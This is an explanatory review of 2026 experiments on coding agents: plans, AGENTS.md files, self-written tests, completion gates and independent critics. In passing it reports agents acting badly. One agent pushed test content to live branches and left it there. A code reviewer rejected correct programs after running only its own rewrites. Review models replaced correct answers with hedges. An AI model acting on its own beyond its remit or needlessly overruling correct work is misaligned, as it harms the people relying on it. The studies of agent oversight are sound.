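Devstral-small had the highest average plan compliance, 0.92 on problems it solved and 0.90 on those it failed. The other models averaged between 0.72 and 0.83. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely when they solved the problem (p = 0.00001 and 0.032), while DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly less closely when it succeeded, because it often skipped reproduction on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Difficulty influences both compliance and success, so these correlations can't show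 whether the plan helped.

Removing the plan is a better test, and all four models solved fewer problems without it. The loss was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, substantial for DeepSeek-V3 and largest for DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek models had often departed from the plan when they had it, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can guide an agent even if the agent does not follow it properly.

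The pattern is less clear than that suggests. GPT-5 mini complied less than DeepSeek-V3 (0.75 to 0.77 against 0.81 to 0.83) but lost much less. The models differ more clearly in how their behavior changed once the plan was removed. Devstral-small mostly still navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini kept much of the sequence but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models largely went from navigation to a patch and skipped much of the testing.

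A compliance score can therefore overstate or understate a plan's influence on an agent. Devstral-small scored high, but it works in much the same way with no plan, so its score is little evidence that the plan influenced it. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan imperfectly, but it did more of the planned work with the plan than without it.

### Has the model already learned the workflow?

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to training. A coding model may learn a workflow from the many examples of bug fixing in its training data. If the written plan describes the same workflow, the model will mostly follow it even when the plan is deleted. Deleting the plan can do more harm to a model that has learned a less complete workflow.

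If this explanation is right, a plan should also matter when it departs from the model's habits, and the results with altered plans give this some support. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. Their success also fell notably. The agents seem to have dropped a step they would otherwise have taken because the plan listed only the other three phases. As in Li, Ning and Kong's retail tasks, a plan can therefore look almost useless in an ablation and still do harm if it is badly written.

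GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it normally used to find and improve faulty patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan, did only slightly worse. Adding a phase caused problems when the model was unfamiliar with it. Telling GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small to run existing tests made little difference, since they already did so unprompted. DeepSeek-V3 had more difficulty with this instruction, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output led it to repair the test environment instead of working on the bug.

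Models sometimes kept to their usual order of steps despite being told to change it. When told to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3 often did go straight to the patch, and it solved 196 problems instead of 191.

The evidence for learned workflows is indirect, because the experiment observed how four models behave without a plan but did not inspect or change their training. The models may instead have memorized the answers. The SWE-bench Verified problems are public, and a model that has seen the correct fix doesn't need a plan or a test to reproduce it. Liu and colleagues suggest that Devstral-small's ability to write correct patches without validation may be a sign of memorization.

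They therefore repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose creators chose code that is less likely to be in training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The models could solve few of these problems, so the comparison used only 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. That selection favors the standard plan, because some of those successes were probably lucky and the luck would not carry over to runs with other plans.

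Reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate, but it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. That could happen without any change in which phases appear. Any regular interruption that mentions the task could have the same effect, and the experiment had no placebo reminder to rule this out.

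### Malformed calls and noise

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest losses in the experiment, but they are also the least reliable. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format in 349 runs. The scaffold could not execute them, returned errors and eventually ended the run. With the added closing summary, this happened in 413 runs.

A request for a summary at the end gives the agent nothing new to do until then, so a collapse this large has little to do with the value of summaries. Liu and colleagues conclude that even small changes to the plan destabilize the model. A change in how the provider served the model could produce the same symptoms. New runs with the standard plan, interleaved with runs of the altered plans, would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, DeepSeek-R1's low scores with altered plans provide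 almost no evidence about the value of reproduction or validation steps.

The fault may also affect the comparison with runs that had no plan, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many malformed calls those runs contained. They report that DeepSeek-R1's runs became shorter and simpler without the plan, which they interpret as settling on an answer too early. Runs that ended because of formatting errors would also be short. Without DeepSeek-R1, the evidence that a loosely followed plan can still help comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.

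The other difficulty is noise, which the repeated runs help to measure. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and counted the problems that each model always solved or never solved. DeepSeek-V3 had 323 of these out of 500, and its results on the other 177 were mixed. When results on a problem are mixed, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs with the same plan disagreed on an average of about 118 problems, or 24%. The equivalent figures are 13% for GPT-5 mini, 26% for Devstral-small and 28% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3's gain of five problems from patching first is therefore too small to distinguish from noise. On the 323 stable problems, patching first changed its success rate from 38.3% to 38%.

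| Model | Solved only without the plan | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 33 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 71 |

The last column is half the number of problems on which two runs with the standard plan disagreed. Nothing in these counts suggests that the plan itself caused many failures. But when Liu and colleagues read the runs, they found a plausible way for it to cause them. Some agents following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing their patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

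Counting only the problems that failed in all three standard runs leaves 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of these are probably luck too, since a problem with a 10% chance of success fails three times in a row 73% of the time.

Repeated runs with the same standard plan differed significantly from one another by the McNemar test, which should rarely happen if only chance separates them. Something in the setup or the model service may have changed between repeats. If so, it could also have changed between plan settings, and the smaller drops in the first table deserve little weight.

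### Instruction files for a code project

Software teams also write standing instructions for coding agents in a file named AGENTS.md (or CLAUDE.md, for Anthropic's coding agent). They keep it in the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. The file usually describes how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which tools and conventions to use. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Several coding agents can write the file on command.

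*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no instruction file, with one the agent had generated, and with one the project's developers had written. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They worked on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no developer-written file, and on 138 new problems from 12 less popular projects that have one. Each agent attempted each problem once per condition.

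| Compared with no file | Generated file, SWE-bench Lite | Generated file, new problems | Developers' file, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) |
| Steps per problem | +2.45 | +3.92 | +3.34 |
| Cost | +20% | +23% | Up to +19% |

The extra cost is well established for the generated files, with p-values below 0.00001. The effect on success is much less certain. The developers' files showed a gain of 2.4 points (p = 0.21), with a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to +6.2 points, so they might do slight harm or be well worth their cost. They did better than the generated files (p = 0.038), but a standard correction for four comparisons would require the smallest p-value to be near 0.0125 or lower.

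The agents acted on what they read. With a file present, they ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools more. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per problem when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that difference may come from the projects themselves, since a team that doesn't use `uv` has no reason to mention it. Still, agents ignoring the file is not a good explanation for the missing gain in success. GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file, but the agents' extra work did not clearly produce more correct patches.

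The benchmark measures only whether the patch passes its tests. If a project requires contributors to use `uv`, the benchmark does not count whether the agent does so. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing down only what the agent needs and cannot already find in the project's documentation.

Overviews of the code come closer to having no effect. Nearly all the instruction files generated by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B-Coder contained one, although agents can explore a folder for themselves. Agents did not reach the relevant files sooner with an overview, which suggests that it did not help them find their way. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer because it ran commands to find and read the instruction file, sometimes repeatedly, when the scaffold had already put the file's text in the prompt.

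Giving GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder files generated by the stronger models raised success by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and lowered it by 3% on the new problems. Neither the length of the file nor the removal of particular kinds of instruction had a clear effect. All the projects used Python, which models know well, and a file might matter more where a project's language or tools are rare.

### Could the file have rescued a failed run?

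Even when the average effect is near zero, the right sentence could have changed the outcome of a few runs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) looked for such cases, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects. The agent received either no instruction file, the full text of AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a set of reference pages it could open when needed. Each combination ran three times.

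Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with either the full text or the reference pages. Codex passed 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the full text and 52.9% with the reference pages. Claude Code had only 15 tasks and Codex had 17, and on most of them an agent either always passed or always failed. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The observed differences are small, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect that a team would care about.

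The failed runs are more informative. Khatri examined near misses, in which the agent's code failed between one and four of the hidden tests. One task in a Firebase library required the code to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. In a compiler project called opshin, an agent knew the relevant rule from reading the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that these agents lacked the skill to make the change, and that a page of project conventions would not have supplied it.

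Before testing this directly, Khatri registered a prediction that the files would not turn these failures into passes. Both agents then repeated the two near misses closest to the files' subject matter, three times under each condition. Codex failed all 18 runs. Claude Code failed every run of the opshin task. On the Firebase task, it passed two of three runs without a file, one of three with the full text and none with the reference pages. Neither agent passed more often with the files, though three runs per condition are too few to conclude that the files did harm.

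The probe used the projects' ordinary AGENTS.md files, so it leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact that the agent needs and cannot work out. Providing such facts is arguably the best reason to write an AGENTS.md file.

A file may also save time without changing the result. The opshin file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The warning could plausibly explain this, but Khatri found the pattern after the fact in five tasks, and the time saving could be chance (p = 0.125). Codex showed no such saving, and Claude Code became slower on the Firebase project.

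Khatri also cites an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output. Khatri suggests that findings may conflict because tasks that are borderline for one agent are trivial or impossible for another. Task difficulty did vary by agent in this way. But Lulla and colleagues measured efficiency, while Gloaguen and colleagues mainly measured success, so both results could be right.

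### Plans that the agent writes itself

An agent that writes its own plan can fit it to the task, whereas a plan from the scaffold is the same for every task. But the agent's plan contains only what the model could already have worked out, so it helps only if writing it down improves the model's reasoning or helps the agent stay on task later.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds, or ways of organizing an agent's work. In the interleaved scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and can revise its approach after every result. In the plan-then-execute scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. The third scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. Five models answered 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions, three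 times each.

The choice of scaffold mattered a good deal for some models. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 17 points apart for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 points apart for GPT-5.5. Gemini did best with plan-then-execute, which was also its cheapest option. For Claude Opus 4.7 the gap was 14 points, widening to 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. With those runs excluded, both scaffolds with a separate planner did clearly better than the interleaved one. On the easier questions Opus did best with the interleaved scaffold, though excluding the faulty runs reduced that gap from 13 points to 3.

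The gains on hard questions may not come from the plan, because the interleaved scaffold also had different tools. It used a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the others had a web search tool and a text editor. A model that finds facts more easily will score higher however it plans. The two scaffolds with the same tools both begin with a plan, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of planning either.

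Starace predicted that plan-then-execute would have an advantage on questions that involve reading files, where the order of operations should matter, but the results contradicted this. Every model ran with its extended reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length before its first action may already do some of the planning, so a required plan could add less.

Asking a model to plan first has also had mixed results on smaller problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured older models' success on 40 solvable planning tasks. The Plan-and-Solve prompt, which asks the model to devise a plan and then work through it, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 75.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45.0% to 65.0%, but did not improve that of the smaller Gemini Flash-Lite. With the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved ten tasks it had previously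 failed and failed two it had previously solved (p = 0.04). Neither this gain nor any other remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 40 tasks, the lack of significance is weak evidence against gains of this size. The results are better evidence that the benefit differs between models.

A plan is more useful if it contains something the agent did not know at the start. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent first attempts a software problem, then condenses what it learned into a short plan of the main steps, dependencies and constraints, which it uses in another attempt. With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, the success rate was 7.2% higher in relative terms than with the same simple scaffold alone. The plan records facts about the particular code that a general workflow or a guess made before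 the first command can't supply. The method also requires an extra run, so an operator deciding whether to use it would want to compare it with an agent that uses the same resources to make two independent attempts and submits the better one.

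## Experiments on self-review and self-written tests

Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that language models often failed to correct their own mistakes without outside feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that GPT-4's success rate on graph-coloring puzzles fell from 16% to 2% when it checked its own solutions, but rose to 38% when a program checked them correctly.

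Today's agents can run their code and see what fails, as well as reread their answers. Several experiments from 2026 test how much a required check adds to what the agents already do.

### Telling agents to write tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one on 83.6% and solved 74.4%, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

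Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of writing tests on any one model, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Write tests | Write tests | No new tests | No new tests |
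| Runs with a new test file | 2.4% → 95.6% | 62.0% → 97.8% | 97.6% → 30.2% | 88.4% → 14.6% |
| Problems solved | 359 → 359 | 371 → 366 | 317 → 304 | 300 → 291 |
| Problems gained and lost | 27 and 27 | 17 and 22 | 43 and 56 | 48 and 57 |
| Change in success rate, 95% interval (points) | −2.8 to +2.8 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −5.8 to +2.2 |
| Input tokens | +9.0% | −3.7% | −49.0% | −32.9% |
| Output tokens | +19.8% | −1.5% | −43.1% | −14.0% |

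All the token changes are statistically significant except Gemini's. None of the changes in success is.

Requiring a test file seems to have had almost no effect on GPT-5.2's success rate, and it increased the amount of text the model wrote by a fifth. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the 27 problems gained and 27 lost, which together make up 11% of the problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on plans, other models' outcomes changed on 13% to 28% of the same problems when they ran again with the same prompt.

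Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents work equally well with and without the test files. The intervals include losses large enough to matter, up to 6.4 points for Kimi and 5.8 for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2's interval is centered on zero but is too wide to rule out a difference of more than 2 points. Each model ran only once per problem under each prompt. The runs with the original prompt came from a public leaderboard, and some used an older version of the scaffold or a different route to the model, so the prompt was not the only difference.

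The two models that were told not to write tests had 91 gains and 113 losses together, and an imbalance this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Kimi also wrote tests anyway in 30% of its runs, which would make any real difference look smaller. An operator could reasonably accept a possible small loss to save a third or half of the input tokens, but should not assume there is no loss.

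The fair comparison covers all 500 problems, because the gains and losses within a subset depend partly on how many of its problems the model solved the first time. DeepSeek solved only 23 of the 58 problems for which it originally wrote no test file, so a second run had more failures to recover than successes to lose. On the problems where it wrote no test file in either run, it gained 11 and lost 3, although its test writing had not changed. Most of its original runs with test files had succeeded, so a second run had more successes to lose. DeepSeek lost 49 and gained 28 of the problems where it stopped writing tests, but for this reason those figures are not clear evidence that stopping did harm.

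The instruction also concerned only new test files. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 could still run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code at the command line, so the result provides little evidence about agents that do no checking at all.

The contents of the files may help explain the small effect. On problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. A printed value helps only if the model notices that the value is wrong. More than half of each model's assertions compared a result with one exact value, which the agent chose itself. An agent that has misunderstood the bug can therefore write a wrong fix and then a test that the fix passes.

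### Instructions, reminders, gates and critics

A test file is only one way to organize checking. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 designs on seven coding models. They selected about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, which consists of jobs done at a command line, and planned three runs of each task for every model and design. The designs belong to four layers:

- Initial instructions tell the agent, before it starts, to test its finished work.
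- Reminders arrive during the run, either right after the agent edits a file or a few turns later.
- Completion gates act when the agent tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect its changes or run checks, while others reject the work and tell it to continue.
- Independent review gives the work to a critic, a separate model that starts with a fresh context and can run its own checks but cannot change anything. The agent then receives the critic's findings and can revise its work.

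Without any of these designs, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the range of average gains within each layer. Costs are multiples of the cost without the design.

| Layer | Gain, Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain, SWE-bench (points) | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
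| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for gates that reject | 1.48–1.56 for gates that reject |
| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend independent review and advise against asking the agent to recheck its own work at the end. The case for independent review is strongest on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the best gate gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the 6.6 gained by the best review, and the main difference was cost.

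The cost figures depend partly on the choice of models. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs a sixth as much per input token as the agent model Qwen3.7-Max but twice as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash. An operator who used a more expensive critic would see a less favorable ratio.

Single models often departed from these averages:

- Kimi-K2.7-Code gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from independent review on SWE-bench. Without Kimi, the average gains from the four review designs fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, while the best gate's average rises to 6.7.
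- DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench with a gate that asked it to inspect its changes, and gained 6.9 points on SWE-bench with the same gate.
- DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 17.9 points on Terminal-Bench from a gate that rejected its work early enough to leave time for repairs. GLM-5.2 and Kimi gained nothing from it.

Many of these departures could be noise, because each model's score under each design comes from roughly 90 attempts. If two identical runs disagree on 22% of tasks, as in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 5 points for the change in one model's score and about 2 points for the average change over seven models. Most of the differences between single models are therefore uninformative, as are many of the differences between designs in the same layer. The average gains from independent review on Terminal-Bench are large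 enough to stand out from the noise.

The designs also share their baseline runs, so baseline scores that were low by chance would make every design look effective. MiniMax-M2.5 improved on SWE-bench under all 17 designs, from the mildest instruction to the strictest gate, and the two Qwen models did the same on Terminal-Bench. These models may benefit from any prompt to check their work, or their baseline scores may have been unusually low. A second set of baseline runs would help distinguish these explanations.

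Zhang and colleagues also had people compare 18 kinds of visual and interactive work, such as games and 3D scenes, without knowing which version had been verified. People slightly preferred the baseline to work produced with initial instructions or reminders, which each scored −3.2 points (wins minus losses). The one gate tested here scored +2.7, and independent review scored between +13.2 and +23.8. An agent checking its own visual work has fewer automatic tests to run, which may be why independent review made more difference here.

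### Checks on finished answers and checks along the way

In these experiments, independent review came only after the agent had finished its work. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews at that point with checks placed earlier. Vestrum is an automated procedure for improving an existing scaffold. A language model reads the records of failed runs and proposes new components, and the procedure keeps a set of them only if its scores on development tasks meet criteria fixed in advance.

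One proposed component was a reviewer for AMA-Bench, a set of questions about long records of agents using tools. It compared every finished answer with the original record and could rewrite the answer. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers. These rewrites corrected 5 answers and introduced errors into 9, while the other 68 did not change whether the answer counted as fully correct.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, a similar reviewer changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a hedge such as "This cannot be confirmed from ...". A wider audit of the claims in answers changed 17 answers, improving none and making 3 worse.

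These counts are small, so they are good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence of harm. If a rewrite were equally likely to repair or break an answer, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42% of the time, and one as uneven as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time. Parashar and colleagues also report two results in the reviewers' favor. A more cautious AMA-Bench reviewer looked only at questions about counts and states, and kept the draft unless the record contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, repairing 6 and breaking 4. On LoCoMo, whole runs with both kinds of final review scored 82.2%, against 80.3% for the version that Vestrum kept. That difference may also reflect other parts of the system, while the counts of changed answers measure only the reviewers' effect.

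The checks that Vestrum kept run before a result can affect later work. On AMA-Bench, the agent takes notes while reading, and a check compares each new note with the passage it came from. During development, this check corrected 17 of the 18 notes it examined. On UltraHorizon, where the agent must discover hidden rules by experimenting, a check tests a proposed rule against the logged observations and withholds the answer if they conflict.

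Parashar and colleagues switched off some of these checks and left everything else unchanged. The average score on UltraHorizon's grid tasks fell from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100, and accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. Both scores fell in all three repetitions. The checks accounted for about half of Vestrum's improvement over the original scaffold.

This does not establish that an early check is better than a late one. The switch-off tests used Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the final reviewers ran on weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The most direct comparison of positions was on LoCoMo, where checking claims when combining evidence scored 79.6%, against 76.3% to 77.0% for checking every answer or none. The difference was four answers, and the three versions also split up questions at different rates.

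An early check should still help more, because a wrong note can spoil every later answer that relies on it, and correcting the note fixes them all. A final reviewer has to find each resulting error separately while also reviewing many correct answers.

An early check can also have no effect. For Terminal-Bench, Vestrum kept a gate that blocks the first edit until the agent has written down what the code must preserve and prepared a script to test it. In development, the agent already did both because of another new instruction, so the gate never blocked an edit. Other early gates did harm by blocking too much. One on UltraHorizon blocked answers in every development run and lowered the score by 10 points.

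### Audits that rarely changed the code

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a demanding form of self-review on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, using Qwen3-Coder-30B. After the agent submitted its fix, the scaffold sent it a long audit prompt up to three times. The prompt told the agent to assume the fix was wrong, work out the correct behavior from the problem description alone, look for the root cause, run the tests, try edge cases and repair any faults it found.

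The agent solved 184 problems with the audits and 189 in a separate set of runs with one attempt and no audits. This difference of one percentage point is well within noise. The audits raised the number of agent steps from 41,332 to 189,371, yet between 78% and 85% of the audit passes changed no code.

An audit should change nothing when the fix is already correct, but the agent failed on about 63% of the problems, so most audits must have examined a wrong fix. Across its initial attempt and the audits, the agent edited an average of only 1.10 different locations per problem, so the audits usually stayed with the first location even when it was wrong.

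The wording of the prompt is unlikely to be the main reason the agent usually left its work unchanged. The prompt was specific enough for a useful review. It included instructions to write tests and not to take the expected answers from the current code, since tests written that way can pass even when the code is wrong.

### Does the review bring new evidence?

The results so far suggest that, to be useful, a review might need to produce new evidence, come from someone other than the author, or be able to reopen the work.

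Mohsin and colleagues provide the cleanest test of new evidence. In another part of their experiment, the agent explored up to eight combinations of location and repair approach, and wrote a test to reproduce the bug. The scaffold ran this test once with the fix and once without it. A useful test fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code. A test that passes on both does not reproduce the bug, so passing it is no evidence that the fix works.

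This search solved 264 problems, but only 237 when Mohsin and colleagues left out the run on the original code. That run also determines when the search abandons a location. Disabling only that rule reduced the total by 8, so most of the loss of 27 came from judging individual fixes less accurately. Without the run, the search also stopped early on 118 problems instead of 102 while solving fewer, which suggests that it more often accepted a wrong fix.

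In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, compared the two on valid and invalid transactions, and found that everything matched. The critic then tried a subtraction that went below zero and found an error that the agent's tests could not reveal. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original left out. The agent reproduced the difference, fixed it and passed.

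Running something is therefore not enough. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* gives a striking example.

The 2026 paper describes a coding agent that judged 300 short programs, 157 of them with bugs, and had permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. The output was new evidence, but only about the corrected version. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs, but it rejected 18% of the correct ones. Every review in which it ran commands ended in a rejection.

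Vestrum's final reviewer on AMA-Bench could also read the evidence in the original record, but it still broke more answers than it fixed. A reviewer can misread good evidence, especially if its instructions encourage it to overrule the draft.

A check is useful to the extent that its results differ between correct and incorrect work. Mohsin and colleagues measured this difference on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect fixes. Before training, 68% of the correct fixes and 30% of the incorrect ones passed their model's self-written tests, and its typical test contained no assertions. They then trained the model with rewards for correct fixes and for tests that fail on faulty versions of the code. After training, 80% of the correct fixes and 12.6% of the incorrect ones passed its tests. On 270 problems kept out of training, having the trained model test the untrained model's fixes raised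 the success rate from 31.9% to 36.5%, without any change to how the fixes were written.

The accuracy of the verdict may matter more than the content of the criticism. In graph-coloring experiments by Stechly and colleagues, a model solved about 40% of the puzzles when it made 15 fresh attempts with a correct checker and no feedback, compared with 37% when it also received detailed criticism. The experiments used an older model and puzzles that a program can check perfectly, and few real tasks can be checked that way.

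### Does it help to use a separate reviewer?

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared self-review with review by other models on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each problem, and every reviewer saw the same solutions. A reviewer could accept a solution or reject it with a written critique, and after a rejection Gemini revised the solution once. No reviewer could run code or look anything up.

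| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Answers broken | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Although Llama was a separate model from the one that wrote the answers, its review changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. Llama could solve almost none of the problems itself, and it accepted nearly everything it reviewed.

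Review by gpt-oss-20b produced a clear gain (p = 0.0005), and self-review did not (p = 0.146), but the evidence that the two differ from each other is much weaker (p = 0.238). gpt-oss-20b may also be better at judging this kind of mathematics, so any difference may not be due to independence alone. The ideal comparison would be a copy of Gemini with different training, but no such model exists.

Self-review found more of the errors, but its rejections were a weak sign that an answer was wrong, because it rejected 35% of the correct answers as well as 85% of the wrong ones. With gpt-oss-20b, it rejected 2% of the correct answers and 56% of the wrong ones, so its rejections were far more reliable.

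The ranking reverses when the reviewers are compared by how many of the answers they accepted were correct. Of the 41 answers that passed self-review unchanged, 7 (17%) were wrong. Of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b accepted, 21 (29%) were wrong. Part of the difference comes from 16 gpt-oss-20b reviews that the scaffold could not read and counted as acceptances. Still, a reviewer that improves the work more can be less reliable when it accepts an answer.

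Evidence on finding errors is also mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6, then gave reviewers an accuracy score that rewards finding real errors and penalizes false alarms. Opus 4.6 scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). GPT-5.4, from another company, did not score significantly better than Opus 4.6 in a fresh conversation, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Opus 4.6.

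*Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, reported a clear advantage for reviewing in a fresh conversation. The later paper excludes one set of same-conversation reviews because Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output, and the advantage over a single self-review is no longer significant.

Combining reviews from different models may still help. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude (p = 0.006). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability as much as from using two different models. Song measured only whether reviewers found errors, not whether anyone fixed them.

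A reviewer can find errors without improving the result. In Vestrum's development runs on Terminal-Bench, a separate reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them did not make the work pass any more of the hidden tests. Vasudev and colleagues also tested a critic separate from the agent. It predicted failure well but mostly lowered success rates.

The gains from independent review in Zhang and colleagues' experiment remain the best evidence for a separate reviewer. But their critic differed from the agent in several ways at once. It was always a different model, started without the agent's history, and ran new checks. Two of the designs gave the critic the agent's full record as well as its changes. On Terminal-Bench, these designs had larger average gains (8.4 and 9.5 points) than the others (5.9 and 6.9), although the full record should have weakened the review if a fresh view were the main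 benefit. On SWE-bench there was no consistent difference.

A separate reviewer is not always necessary. On one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for log files, and its pattern missed dates that came before the IP address. In one run, an independent critic found the omission. In another, a gate rejected the work without saying what was wrong, and MiniMax found the omission by itself. It fixed the pattern and passed in both runs, but failed in the run that had neither the critic nor the gate.

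### Can the review reopen the work?

A review can improve a result only if someone can still change it afterwards. Designs also differ in how strongly they push the agent to resume work. Zhang and colleagues compared two gates that sent the agent automated messages, one asking it to inspect its changes and the other rejecting its attempt to finish. The request to inspect raised success by an average of 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 on SWE-bench, while the rejection raised it by 4.0 and 5.3 points.

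The records from Terminal-Bench suggest why. After a request to inspect, the typical agent took 4 to 6 more steps, depending on the model, and changed a file in 38% to 66% of runs. After a rejection worded as a message from the user, it took 12 to 19 more steps and changed a file in 86% to 96% of runs. The rejection led to more work, and some of it fixed real errors. The extra effort may also have helped without any real review, as a longer time limit might.

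More changes do not always improve results. The user's rejection led to edits in nearly every run but raised Terminal-Bench scores by an average of only 2.1 points. With a gentler gate, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by publishing test content to the live branches, left the content there and failed. In the run without the gate, it restored the branches and passed.

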